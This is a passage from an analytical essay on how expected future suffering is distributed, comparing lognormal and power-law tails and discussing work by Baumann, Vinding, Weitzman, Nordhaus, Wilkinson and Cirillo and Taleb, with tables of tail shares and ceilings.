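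S most clearly fails the condition that no single factor may dominate. The ranges estimated so far are about thirty orders of magnitude for R, eleven for f, seven for d, six for T and perhaps five for i. If each range covers the same number of standard deviations, R accounts for 900/(900 + 121 + 49 + 36 + 25), or about 80 percent, of the variance of the logarithm of S. The distribution of S therefore takes much of its shape from R, and there is no reason to expect R to be lognormal. The available starlight increases by about nine orders of magnitude from Earth to the Solar System and by eleven from there to the Milky Way. Unless many futures stop partway between these stages, the distribution of S could have several humps about ten orders of magnitude apart.

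A lognormal is easier to defend within a single stage of settlement. Once R is roughly known, f has the widest range, but it accounts for only about half of the remaining variance. A modeler could use a separate lognormal for each stage and weight them by how likely each stage is. The overall mean would then depend heavily on the probability of reaching the largest stage, which cannot be derived from the central limit theorem.

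## How much of the expected suffering lies in the worst few percent of futures?

If suffering within one stage of settlement is roughly lognormal, its spread determines how much of the expected total comes from extreme futures. Baumann's "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis" is the claim that most of the expected total comes from such futures. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, he ranks all possible futures by how much suffering they contain and takes the worst ones, which together have a 1 percent probability. The tail share is the fraction of expected suffering that these futures contribute. For example, if 99 of 100 equally likely futures contain one unit of suffering each and the last contains 99 units, the tail share is half.

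Baumann suggests counting the hypothesis as true if the worst 1 percent of futures contribute more than half of expected suffering, or if the worst 5 percent contribute more than 80 percent, though he acknowledges that these thresholds are arbitrary. He also considers the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every future contains the same amount of suffering and approaches 1 when a tiny fraction of futures contains nearly all of it. His example threshold is 0.75, somewhat above the 0.61 to 0.68 he gives for global income. For a lognormal distribution, the coefficient is erf(σ/2), where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 toward 1. The coefficient is therefore 0.52 for σ = 1 and 0.84 for σ = 2.

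Two distributions can have the same Gini coefficient but differ widely in how much of the suffering comes from the worst 1 percent of futures. If three-quarters of futures contained no suffering and the rest contained equal amounts, the Gini coefficient would be 0.75 and the worst 1 percent would contribute 4 percent of the total. A lognormal distribution with σ = 1.63 has the same Gini coefficient, but its worst 1 percent contribute 24 percent. The share from the worst futures is therefore the better measure for someone deciding whether to study disasters.

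### The tail share of a lognormal

The formula for the tail share uses the previous section's result that contributions to the mean form the original bell curve, shifted up by σ standard deviations. The worst 1 percent of futures lie more than 2.326 standard deviations above the middle of the original curve. That cutoff is only 2.326 − σ above the middle of the shifted curve, so the area beyond it is

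tail share of the worst 1 percent = Φ(σ − 2.326)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point x standard deviations above its mean. For the worst 5 percent, 1.645 replaces 2.326.

Economists use the same mathematics for incomes. *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) gives the share of total income that goes to the poorest fraction p of people as Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − σ), if incomes are lognormal. Setting p to 0.99 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the formula above. This formula doesn't depend on the median, so doubling the suffering in every future leaves the tail share unchanged.

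| Spread, σ | Spread in orders of magnitude | Share from the worst 1 percent | Share from the worst 5 percent | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 9% | 26% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 37% | 64% | 0.84 |
| 2.303 | 1 | 49% | 74% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 75% | 91% | 0.97 |
| 4.605 | 2 | 99% | 99.8% | 0.999 |

The worst 1 percent of futures account for more than half of the expected suffering once σ exceeds 2.326, just above one order of magnitude. Their share is between 20 and 80 percent only if the spread is between about 0.64 and 1.38 orders of magnitude. Anyone who thinks that extreme futures matter a good deal but don't dominate is implicitly claiming that the spread is in this fairly narrow range.

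The formula can overstate the share when a product is only approximately lognormal. In the worked example with 243 equally likely combinations, the worst 1 percent contribute 68 percent of the expected total. Under a lognormal with the same spread, they would contribute 97 percent. Both figures exceed Baumann's threshold, but a modeler who relied on the lognormal would attribute only 3 percent of the expected total to the other 99 percent of futures, instead of 32 percent.

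### Wars, natural disasters and crime

Before turning to future suffering, Baumann asks whether the worst cases dominate in other areas. He considers the evidence fairly strong for war, where researchers have found that death tolls follow a Pareto distribution, the standard distribution with a power-law tail. The chance that a war kills more than x people is proportional to 1/x^α, where α is the Pareto index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Baumann gives the Gini coefficient as 1/(2α − 1) and says that a Pareto index close to 1 would support the hypothesis that the worst cases dominate.

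The studies he cites found even heavier tails than that. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. For conflicts above 25,000 deaths, their estimate implies an index of about 0.67. Baumann's formula would give an impossible Gini coefficient of 3, because it works only when the mean is finite, and a Pareto distribution with an index of 1 or less has an infinite mean. Cirillo and Taleb point out that the true mean must be finite, since no war can kill more people than are alive. If war deaths follow a Pareto distribution with their index from 25,000 up to 7.2 billion, the world population they use, the worst 1 percent of wars account for about 86 percent of expected deaths.

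Baumann refers readers to *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) for values of the index. The paper reports exponents of 1.54 to 1.64 for conflicts, but these describe how fast the probability density falls, and the Pareto index is smaller by 1. An exponent of 1.54 therefore corresponds to an index of 0.54, which again implies an infinite mean unless something limits the size of wars. Using 1.54 as the index in Baumann's formula would give a Gini coefficient of 0.48 and wrongly suggest that wars are less unequal than incomes.

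War deaths provide a simpler check that doesn't require fitting a curve. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti count about 40.2 million deaths in 662 wars between 1816 and 2007, using the standard Correlates of War data. The same project attributes 16.6 million battle deaths to the Second World War, or 41 percent of that total. That war is only 0.15 percent of the list, so the worst 1 percent, six or seven wars, must account for an even larger share of the deaths.

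Researchers are less sure of the tail's exact shape. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, found that a power law fits wars between states only above about 7,000 battle deaths. González-Val (2015), in *War size distribution*, studied wars of several kinds and could not rule out a lognormal, even for the larger ones. This uncertainty matters for predicting wars worse than any so far, but it doesn't change how concentrated past deaths have been.

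Wars also resemble the factor model in how they grow. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) describes each year's deaths as the previous year's multiplied by an escalation factor. In its data on conflicts since 1946, deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold or even a hundredfold in a year as to fall by the same factor. Without escalation, the model produced too few large wars. The median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, less than a two-thousandth of the number who died in the Second World War.

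Natural disasters look similar. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's exponents for disaster deaths imply Pareto indices between 0.48 and 0.81, and *Natural disasters, casualties and power laws* also reports strong evidence for power laws in casualties worldwide. Baumann offers no data on crime. He observes that homicide is much worse than theft, but he isn't sure whether the worst crimes do the most harm overall. Police forces spend a significant part, but not all, of their resources on the worst crimes.

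From these cases, Baumann concludes that common sense moderately supports a focus on the worst outcomes. He notes that people don't constantly worry about very bad but unlikely events, such as an earthquake that kills half the population. But people's worries are weak evidence of where the expected harm lies, because they come from experience and the rarest disasters may not have happened yet. After adjusting past wars for population growth, Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average size of a large war is about twice the historical average, so people who judged the danger from history alone would underestimate it. The data on wars and disasters therefore support the hypothesis more strongly than Baumann's summary of common sense does.

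### What a span of six orders of magnitude implies

Future suffering could be more concentrated than deaths in war. Baumann considers the argument that most futures contain almost no suffering relative to the physical maximum, so the worst could be many orders of magnitude worse. He doubts that this range is unusually wide, since war deaths also span many orders of magnitude. He finds it unclear whether expected suffering, averaged over unknowns such as the size of the universe, varies by more than about six orders of magnitude between possible states of civilization. He thinks extreme cases are more likely to dominate the final totals than these averages.

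A span of six orders of magnitude would be wide enough that the worst few percent of futures could contain a large part of the expected suffering. Wars between states in the Correlates of War data span only about four orders of magnitude, from 1,000 battle deaths (the minimum for inclusion) to 16.6 million, yet one war accounts for a large part of all deaths.

For a lognormal, the share of expected suffering in the worst 1 percent of futures depends on how much of the probability Baumann's "six orders of magnitude" covers, which he doesn't specify. A lognormal has no largest value, so the 
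span must be a range that contains most outcomes. If it contains the middle 95 percent, it is 3.92 standard deviations wide. Six orders of magnitude are 13.8 in natural logarithms, so σ is 13.8/3.92, or about 3.5, and the worst 1 percent of futures contain Φ(1.2), or 88 percent, of the expected suffering. If the range contains the middle 99.9 percent, it is 6.58 standard deviations wide, σ is about 2.1, and the share is 41 percent.

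| Span in orders of magnitude | Tail share if the span covers 95% of outcomes | If it covers 99% | If it covers 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| 4 | 51% | 30% | 18% |
| 6 | 88% | 64% | 41% |
| 8 | 99% | 89% | 68% |

(All shares are for the worst 1 percent of futures.)

A range of six orders of magnitude is therefore compatible with a moderate tail share only if almost no probability lies outside it. Someone who pictures a fairly good future and a fairly terrible one, and then estimates the ratio between them, is unlikely to have covered 99.9 percent of the possibilities. But Baumann offers six orders as a doubtful upper figure. If the true span is four, the tail share is only about half, even if the range covers just 95 percent of the possibilities.

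Baumann also considers whether we have more specific reasons to expect extreme suffering. Writers on s-risks have described ways it could happen, such as one powerful agent threatening another. Baumann thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out such threats on a large scale, and he notes that people can tell equally detailed stories about a third world war. But a very unlikely mechanism can still account for most of the expected suffering. To show that threats matter little, he would have to compare their probability with how much worse they would make the future.

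Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, roughly compares three possible futures: one with no severe suffering, one with about as much as the world has now, and one with suffering on an astronomical scale. He thinks the worst future would contain many orders of magnitude more suffering than anything so far, and he finds it hard to argue that its probability is low enough to cancel this difference.

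Those two judgments imply that the worst futures account for a much larger share of expected suffering than "moderate" suggests. Suppose the middle future has a 50 percent chance and the worst one contains a million times as much suffering. The worst future then accounts for half of the expected total even if its chance is only 1 in 2 million. If its chance is 1 percent, it accounts for more than 99.99 percent.

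Baumann nevertheless recommends a moderate focus on worst cases. In his earlier essay, this meant devoting a significant fraction of the available resources to them and the rest to other outcomes. He worries about "Pascalian" reasoning, in which tiny chances of enormous stakes determine every decision. That worry may justify dividing effort more broadly, but it isn't evidence that expected suffering is spread widely. On his figures, the worst 1 percent of futures probably account for between a third and nine-tenths of expected suffering, and the upper half of that range is at least as plausible as the lower half.

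### Vinding's objections

Even if the worst futures contain a large share of expected suffering, that may not justify concentrating on a few scenarios. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Magnus Vinding assumes for the sake of argument that future suffering has a heavy tail and considers what would follow. He begins with inequality in the United States, where, by his figures, the top 1 percent of earners received about 6 percent of all income in 2019 and the top 20 percent received roughly half. Wealth was more concentrated. In 2007, the richest 1 percent owned 35 percent of it, the next 4 percent owned 27 percent, and the bottom 60 percent owned less than 5 percent. Vinding concludes that a heavy tail is a good reason to pay less attention to the mildest futures, but doesn't imply that nearly all effort should go to the small fraction that are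 worst.

How reassuring this is depends on the spread. A lognormal with σ = 0.77 (about 0.33 orders of magnitude) matches Vinding's figure for the top 1 percent of earners, and one with σ = 1.94 (about 0.84 orders) matches all three of his figures for wealth. If 95 percent of futures span six orders of magnitude, the spread is about 1.5 orders, and half of the expected suffering comes from the worst 1 in 4,700 futures. American wealth would then be a poor guide to how wide the tail is. Vinding calls it quite uncertain whether future suffering follows a similar distribution.

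Vinding's point about variety holds for any spread. The richest 1 percent of Americans are more than three million people who made their money in many different industries, and the worst 1 percent of futures could be just as varied. His most extreme example is the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts in which 135 words, or 0.27 percent of the vocabulary, make up half of the text. If 135 kinds of suffering similarly made up half of all suffering, trying to prevent them would still require a broad focus.

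The number 135 is not an estimate, because futures, unlike words, can be divided as finely as we like. How many separate problems we would have to solve depends on whether the worst futures share causes. A sadistic dictator could produce as much suffering as an economy whose digital workers feel pain, but removing the dictator would do nothing for the workers. The spread σ doesn't measure this difference, because it describes only the amounts of suffering. Baumann accepts a version of this point and credits it to Vinding: one can believe that extreme outcomes dominate and still prefer broad strategies, because the worst futures may include kinds that nobody has thought of. Vinding adds that broad efforts, such as persuading more people to care about reducing suffering, might also prevent more suffering if they are easier to carry out.

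Income and word counts are distributed across people and words that exist together. A distribution of suffering could similarly describe sources, such as wild animals or digital workers, which can all exist in the same future. The tail share in Baumann's hypothesis instead concerns scenarios, only one of which will happen. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a future with 1,000 units of suffering, divided equally among 100 sources, and that every other future contains one unit. The worst 1 percent of scenarios then account for 91 percent of expected suffering, even though each source accounts for only 1 percent of the suffering in the worst future.

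Baumann argues from the sources of today's suffering that the present doesn't really support his hypothesis. He thinks it is unclear whether factory farming is by far the largest human-caused source, as people often say, once we consider industrial fishing, insect farming and the animals that people harm incidentally. He recognizes that sources and scenarios are different, but he expects the two to be closely correlated, because each source of suffering today is a scenario that altruists in the past could have worried about. The example above shows how this correlation can fail. Even if no single source dominates today, a few futures could still account for most of the expected suffering.

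## When is the upper tail heavier than lognormal?

The tail shares calculated so far for future suffering assume a lognormal distribution, whose mean is finite however wide its spread. A power-law tail can have an infinite mean, as the tails fitted to war deaths do. If the chance that S exceeds x falls as 1/x^α, the mean is finite only if α is above 1, because each further order of magnitude contributes 10^(1 − α) times as much to the mean as the one before it. With α = 2, each contributes a tenth as much as the last, so the total is finite. With α = 1, each contributes the same amount, and with α = 0.5, each contributes about three times as much as the last, so in both cases the total grows without limit.

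A power-law tail doesn't always give the worst outcomes a larger share of the mean than a lognormal does. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the worst 1 percent of outcomes contribute 10 percent of the mean, compared with 49 percent for a lognormal with a spread of one order of magnitude. The Pareto share rises to 66 percent at α = 1.1 and approaches 100 percent as α falls toward 1.

We often can't tell a lognormal from a power law using data. Over a limited range, a wide lognormal looks like a power law whose exponent slowly rises. In the five-factor example (σ = 5.15), the exponent is 0 at the median and rises by about 0.09 with each order of magnitude. It passes 1 at 11.5 orders above the median, where outcomes contribute most to the mean. *Lognormals and friends*, a set of lecture slides, shows a lognormal and a power law that nearly agree over four orders of magnitude. We have no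 data on future suffering, so the case for a heavier tail has to rest on the ways one could arise, of which there are at least four.

### One power-law factor is enough

Suppose that duration has a power-law tail, so that T exceeds t with probability t^−α for any t above 1, in some suitable unit. Let Y be the product of the other four factors. If Y has the value y, then S exceeds x only if T exceeds x/y, which has probability y^α × x^−α when x is larger than y. Averaging over the possible values of Y gives, for large x,

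P(S > x) ≈ (average of Y^α) × x^−α

The product has the same exponent as T, and the other factors change only the constant in front. Cui and Wang (2024) state this result, Breiman's theorem, in full in *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector*. It requires T and Y to be independent and the average of Y^p to be finite for some p slightly above α. Lognormal factors always meet the second condition, so no number of them can change the exponent set by one power-law factor. Cui and Wang also prove versions for certain kinds of dependence, in which the constant changes but the exponent doesn't. If two independent factors have power-law tails, the product has the smaller exponent.

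However, the power law may describe totals accurately only far into the upper tail. If α is 0.5 and each of the other four factors is lognormal with a spread of one order of magnitude, extreme totals are about 14 times as likely as they would be with those factors fixed at their medians. But the power-law formula becomes accurate only for totals well beyond 4.6 orders of magnitude above the total when T is 1 and the other factors are at their medians. If α is 1, the figure is 9.2 orders. A modeler could therefore find that a lognormal fits nearly all simulated futures and still be wrong about whether the mean exists.

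### Exponential growth that stops at a random time

A civilization's resources might follow a power law because nobody knows when growth will stop. Suppose its power grows at a rate g per year, and each year brings a chance λ that growth stops for good. To reach x times its starting level, growth must last ln(x)/g years. The chance of that is

e^(−λ ln(x)/g) = x^(−λ/g)

Reed and Hughes show in *Power-law distributions from exponential processes* that the exponent is therefore λ/g, the stopping rate divided by the growth rate. With growth of 2 percent a year and a yearly stopping chance of 1 percent, the exponent is 0.5. Power then has a 10 percent chance of growing at least a hundredfold and a 0.1 percent chance of growing at least a millionfold. Each extra century of growth multiplies power by 7.4, and growth has a 37 percent chance of lasting through it, so each century contributes about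 2.7 times as much to the mean as the last, and the mean is infinite. If growth were only 0.5 percent a year, the exponent would be 2, and the mean would be just twice the starting level.

Reed and Hughes extend the result from steady growth to quantities that rise and fall at random. This is relevant to Baumann's picture of many independent factors, because multiplying a random number of random factors can produce a power law instead of the lognormal that a fixed number tends toward. Suppose each step doubles or halves a quantity with equal chances, and the process has a 10 percent chance of stopping after each step. A typical run ends near where it began. But the average step multiplies the quantity by 1.25, and 90 percent of runs continue, so each further step contributes 1.125 times as much to the mean as the last. The mean is therefore infinite, and the tail exponent is about 0.67.

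Reed and Hughes wanted to explain patterns in biology, where their mechanism has had mixed success. Their model of growing networks predicts that the number of nodes with k links falls as k^−3. Published estimates of that exponent are 3.4 for a network of sexual partners, 2.4 for yeast proteins and about 1.1 for two small food webs.

For the mechanism to apply to R, exponential growth would have to continue far beyond anything on record. At 2 percent a year, humanity would be using the Sun's entire output in about 1,500 years, and physical limits would slow growth soon after. In the model, growth has a 1 in 4.5 million chance of lasting that long, yet the infinite mean comes entirely from runs longer than this.

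### An uncertain ending rate

Even if nothing grows, duration can have a power-law tail when the constant ending rate λ is unknown. The probability of lasting more than t years is then the average of e^(−λt) over the possible values of λ, whereas a known λ gives only an exponential tail.

The economist Martin Weitzman (2013), in *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening*, works this out for a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−λ/b), and its mean is ab. Multiplying the density by e^(−λt) produces a curve of the same form, with 1/b + t in place of 1/b. The area under the new curve is smaller by a factor of (1 + bt)^a, so

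P(T > t) = (1 + bt)^−a

For long durations this is a power law with exponent a. In the table, the average ending rate is always 1 in 1,000 per year.

| Belief about the ending rate | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.005% | 10^-434 | 1,000 years |
| Gamma, a = 2 | 3% | 0.0004% | 2,000 years |
| Gamma, a = 1 | 9% | 0.1% | infinite |
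| Gamma, a = 0.5 | 22% | 2% | infinite |

The parameter a describes how much probability the modeler gives to ending rates λ very close to zero. The chance that λ is below a tiny value x is roughly proportional to x^a. Whether the mean is infinite therefore depends on the modeler's beliefs about ending rates far too low to measure.

In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) derives an exponent of 1 by treating every ending rate between zero and some maximum as equally likely. The tail can remain a power law even if the state becomes more fragile with age. For example, the exponent is 2 if the ending rate rises in proportion to the state's age at an unknown pace. But if the ending rate certainly exceeds some positive minimum, however small, the tail eventually becomes exponential and the mean is finite. Ord also warns that the infinite means come from durations many orders of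 magnitude longer than the data support, where something nobody has modeled might intervene.

A distribution with an infinite mean can also have a modest mean once durations are capped. When a = 1 in the table, each order of magnitude of duration beyond a few thousand years adds about 2,300 years to the mean, so counting only the first ten trillion years of any state gives a mean of about 23,000 years. When a = 0.5, the same cap gives a mean of about 140 million years.

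Weitzman applied his formula to warming instead of time. He used estimates by 14 climate scientists of how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The scientists disagreed about how quickly the probability of extreme warming falls, and he treated that rate as uncertain. Given that warming exceeds 4.5°C, his formula gives a 1.7 percent chance that it exceeds 10°C, compared with 0.25 percent if the rate equals its average. He calls the example extremely crude. His fitted exponent is about 5.5, so uncertainty about the rate made the tail much heavier here, but not nearly heavy enough to make the mean infinite.

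### An unknown spread

So far σ has been a known number, but a modeler might be unsure of it too. A lognormal's mean, e^(σ²/2) times the median, rises extremely fast as the spread widens:

| Spread in orders of magnitude | Mean as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 |
| 3 | 2 × 10^10 |
| 5 | 6 × 10^28 |
| 10 | 10^115 |

Suppose the spread σ is almost certainly one order of magnitude, but has a one in a billion chance of being ten orders of magnitude. That small chance raises the mean from 14 times the median to about 10^106 times the median. If σ has no upper limit and the probability of larger values falls only as a power of σ, the mean is infinite.

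Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how this could happen to someone who learns σ from data. The modeler starts with beliefs about σ proportional to σ^−k and then sees n observations of a normally distributed quantity y, whose middle is known to be zero. After averaging over what σ might be, the modeler's density for the next value of y is proportional to

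(1 + y²/(nv))^(−(n + k)/2)

where v is the average of the squared observations. This is a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal curve in the middle but falls only as a power of y in the tails. Breiman's theorem explains the shape. *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) treats a Student-t quantity as a normal one multiplied by a heavy-tailed random scale, and the scale passes on its exponent.

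The mean of S is infinite because S = e^y, where y is the logarithm of S, and e^y grows faster than any power of y shrinks. More data make extreme values less likely but never make the mean finite. With 30 observations and k = 1, a value ten standard deviations above the middle is still about three trillion times as likely as under a normal curve.

### Weitzman's Dismal Theorem

Weitzman, who credits the basic example to the econometrician John Geweke, used it to ask how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit in about two centuries. That unit matters more the poorer future people turn out to be, so the amount depends on the chance that climate change leaves them with almost nothing. When the spread is unknown and losses have no limit, this amount is infinite.

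To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption and linked it to how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, by analogy with the value economists put on preventing a death. His "Dismal Theorem" states that, for any finite amount of data, the amount worth sacrificing rises without limit as this value rises without limit and the minimum falls toward zero. In one of his illustrations, the value is a thousand times annual consumption per person. A society facing a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe should be willing to give up about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid it.

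The proof requires that the probability of large σ fall no faster than a power of σ, and that risk aversion stay above some positive level even at very low consumption. His model has only two periods, so nobody can learn and change course. The theorem doesn't depend on the normal distribution, and would hold even if losses were bounded for every known σ, as long as σ could be arbitrarily large. The factor model doesn't need the assumption about risk aversion, because S is already the exponential of an uncertain logarithm.

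In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the economist William Nordhaus agreed that Weitzman made an important point about choosing distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. It no longer holds if the prior gives very large values of σ much less probability, or if the possible losses are limited. Weitzman accepted this, but replied that the answer would then be a large finite number that depends on an arbitrary limit. The same problem arises with suffering. A modeler who rules out spreads above three orders of magnitude gets a mean of at most 2 × 10^10 times the median, while one who allows up to five could get 6 × 10^28 times.

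This reply shows that expected values can be fragile, but it gives no reason to believe in an infinite one. Beliefs proportional to σ^−k leave some probability for a spread of a thousand orders of magnitude, which nobody would propose as a serious estimate. Weitzman chose them because they favor no particular unit of measurement, which is little evidence about how the future works. Corey Dethier thinks that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities should count in political decisions.

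### Wilkinson's model of the distant future

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (*Ergo*, 2026), Hayden Wilkinson argues that the expected value of the future may be undefined. He considers people who hold that a life matters equally whenever it occurs, that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in all its lives, and that the best option has the highest expected value. If every option's expected value is undefined, these people can't say that saving a child is better than doing nothing.

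An undefined expected value is different from an infinite one. Wilkinson counts good lives as positive and bad ones as negative. If both tails are heavy enough, good futures contribute an infinite positive amount and bad ones an infinite negative amount, and their sum is undefined. Philosophers illustrate this with the Pasadena game, whose possible outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. Adding these terms in a different order can give any total. Wilkinson considers the possibility that someone will play such a game, but he grants that we might be entitled to rule it out, and he puts more weight on a model.

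The model begins at a date so distant that we have almost no evidence about what happens afterward. Wilkinson thinks it would be wildly overconfident to give life no chance of surviving until then. From that date on, life exists in separate clusters, which the expansion of the universe may carry so far apart that they can't affect one another. Each year, every cluster has a fixed chance of founding a new one and a fixed chance of dying out. The total value is proportional to the number of cluster-years (the lifespans of all the clusters added together), and the average cluster-year is equally likely to be good or bad.

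Suppose the founding and dying rates are both r. The mathematics of such processes, which Reed and Hughes also use, implies that descendants of one cluster still exist after t years with probability 1/(1 + rt). If they do, there are about 1 + rt clusters on average, and the total over the t years is roughly r × t² cluster-years. To produce more than x cluster-years, life must therefore last about √(x/r) years. The probability of this is about 1/√(rx), a power law with an exponent of 0.5. If r is one in a million, life has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another billion years and producing on the order of 10^12 cluster-years.

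Wilkinson replaces the exact distribution with a simpler curve he calls the Aquila game. It has similar tails in both directions, and its expected value is undefined. If it has any probability above zero of being right, combining it with other models still leaves the overall expected value undefined.

He uses this point to answer the main objections. An event such as a change in the laws of physics might destroy every cluster at once, but we can't be sure that such an event is possible, and the chance that it isn't is enough to preserve the tails. Another objection is that growth must eventually stop, but the chance that it doesn't have to is also enough. If good futures are more likely than bad ones, the curve is lopsided, but both tails are still too heavy.

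The model is more sensitive to its rates than these answers suggest. Wilkinson assumes that clusters found new ones at least as often as they die out, and also says that an infinite total has zero probability. Both can be true only if the two rates are exactly equal. If clusters found new ones 10 percent more often than they die out, there is about a 9 percent chance that they never die out and the total is infinite, an outcome he deliberately sets aside. If they found new ones slightly less often than they die out, the mean is finite. For example, it is 100 million cluster-years if the dying rate is one in a million per year and the founding rate is 1 percent lower. Uncertainty about the gap between the rates can make the mean infinite again, as uncertainty about the ending rate did, but only if the gap could be arbitrarily close to zero.

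The weakest assumption is that clusters can keep founding new ones. The cosmic expansion that protects them from one another's disasters also puts new places to settle out of reach. Wilkinson mentions that people might create new universes and move into them, which some physicists consider possible. His argument needs only a nonzero probability of something like this, so it rests on a reluctance to rule out speculative physics completely, not on evidence that life will spread this way.

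### Comparing options without an expected value

One response is to give extreme outcomes less weight, so that each further increase in value counts for less. Wilkinson shows that this can produce finite numbers, but he proposes Invariant Value Theory as a way to compare options without adopting that attitude to risk. To value an option under this theory, we order its possible outcomes from worst to best, remove the same small fraction of probability from each end, and calculate the mean of the rest. If this mean approaches a fixed number as the removed fraction shrinks towards zero, that number is the option's value. When good and bad outcomes mirror each other, they cancel and the value is zero.

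For lopsided cases, he subtracts one option's value at each percentile from the other's and adds up the differences in the same way. Saving a child adds a fixed amount at every percentile, so it comes out better than doing nothing, as it should.

If option A is better than option B, giving each the same chance of being replaced by some third option C shouldn't change that, but under Wilkinson's theory it can. He argues that any theory that avoids this problem must give up some other plausible principle. Removing equal fractions from both ends may also seem arbitrary, though he points out that only equal fractions always make symmetric gains and losses cancel.

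Much of this also applies to suffering alone. Even good civilizations probably contain some suffering. If the amount per cluster-year has a light enough tail and doesn't depend on the number of clusters, Breiman's theorem gives S the same exponent of 0.5. Since S is never negative, its mean would be infinite instead of undefined, and the order of addition wouldn't matter. The worry about removing equal fractions also goes away, because only the upper end causes problems. But expected values alone still couldn't rank two options with infinite expected suffering.

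A theory that compares options percentile by percentile could rank them, with a result much like one that Wilkinson accepts for good futures. Suppose the chance that S exceeds x is c/√x for large x. Cutting c by 1 percent lowers S by about 2 percent at every high percentile, and those reductions add up to infinity. The theory therefore ranks that cut above preventing any fixed amount of suffering for certain, even if the model has only a one in a trillion chance of being right.

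## When is the upper tail lighter than lognormal?

Future suffering probably has a largest possible value, so its mean is finite. The sentient share f can't exceed 1, and neither can the fraction of their time that minds spend suffering. Reachable energy is finite, so R × T also has a limit. A lognormal gives some probability to every positive number, including values above these limits. For example, if f has a median of 0.1 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, its lognormal mean is 1.4, which implies that sentient minds use more power on average than the civilization has. Treating every value above 1 as 1 lowers the mean to 0.3.

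### What a ceiling does to the mean

A ceiling on the total can have a much larger effect. In the five-factor example (σ = 5.15), the mean is about 570,000 times the median. If S can't exceed a million times its median, and every future above that level is moved down to it, the mean falls to about 7,600 times the median, though fewer than 0.4 percent of futures change. Futures below the ceiling contribute about 3,900 times the median, which is Φ(2.68 − 5.15), or 0.7 percent, of the original mean. Futures at the ceiling contribute the other 3,650, which is their probability, 0.00365, multiplied by a million.

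| Ceiling as a multiple of the median | Mean as a multiple of the median | Share from the worst 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 130 | 8% |
| 10^6 | 7,600 | 82% |
| 10^9 | 100,000 | 99% |
| 10^12 | 370,000 | 99.6% |
| None | 570,000 | 99.8% |

A ceiling on suffering hardly changes the tail share unless the ceiling is quite low. The worst 1 percent of futures can add at most 1 percent of the ceiling to the mean, so they can supply more than half of the mean only if the ceiling is over 50 times the mean. The ceiling seems likely to be that high if most futures contain almost no suffering relative to the physical maximum, an argument Baumann considers in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* A ceiling could then greatly reduce expected suffering and still leave most of it in the worst futures.

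Limits on individual factors can matter even when the total is far below its own ceiling. A civilization that depends on the Sun has about five billion years, which is five times the guess for T in the worked example. If T is lognormal with a spread of one order of magnitude, this limit reduces its mean from 14 times the median to 2 times. If the factors are independent, the mean of S also falls about sevenfold. With the same spread, the limit of 1 on f lowers the mean by only about 15 percent, because 1 is a thousand times the guess of 0.001.

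### How well do we know the ceilings?

A known maximum can make it possible to estimate a mean that would otherwise appear infinite. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Using the method from their work on war, they transformed the death counts so that the maximum, the world population of 7.7 billion, became infinite. They then fitted a power-law tail to the transformed data and converted the result back. The fitted tail has a Pareto index of about 0.62, which would imply an infinite mean if deaths had no limit. With the limit, they estimated that epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths kill 20.1 million people on average, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

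Cirillo and Taleb knew this limit only because they knew the size of the population. They could not have found it from the death tolls alone. As they explain in their study of war, tails with and without a distant limit are almost identical until close to the limit, and no conflict in their data killed more than 19 percent of the people then alive. They didn't need a precise figure for the limit, since doubling it on a tail with an index of 0.62 raises the mean by only about 30 percent.

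Estimates of the ceiling on future suffering could be wrong by much more than a factor of two. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. If a modeler had set the ceiling at a million times the median and then raised it a billionfold, the mean would rise about 70-fold under the five-factor lognormal and about 30,000-fold with a power-law tail whose exponent is 0.5, as in Wilkinson's model.

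The limit on intensity is even less certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell and Fyodor Dostoevsky, who described joys for which they would give up years of life. They suspect both men of exaggerating, but note that the two had very similar brains and that nobody knows what other kinds of minds could feel. The same uncertainty applies to pain. A finite energy supply limits how much computation a civilization can do, but we know of no rule for converting computation into intensity.

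When the ceiling is uncertain, its higher possible values influence the mean most. If the ceiling has a 90 percent chance of being 10^6 times the median and a 10 percent chance of being 10^12 times the median, the mean of the five-factor example is about 44,000 times the median, and about 85 percent of that mean comes from the higher ceiling.

### When every factor is a share

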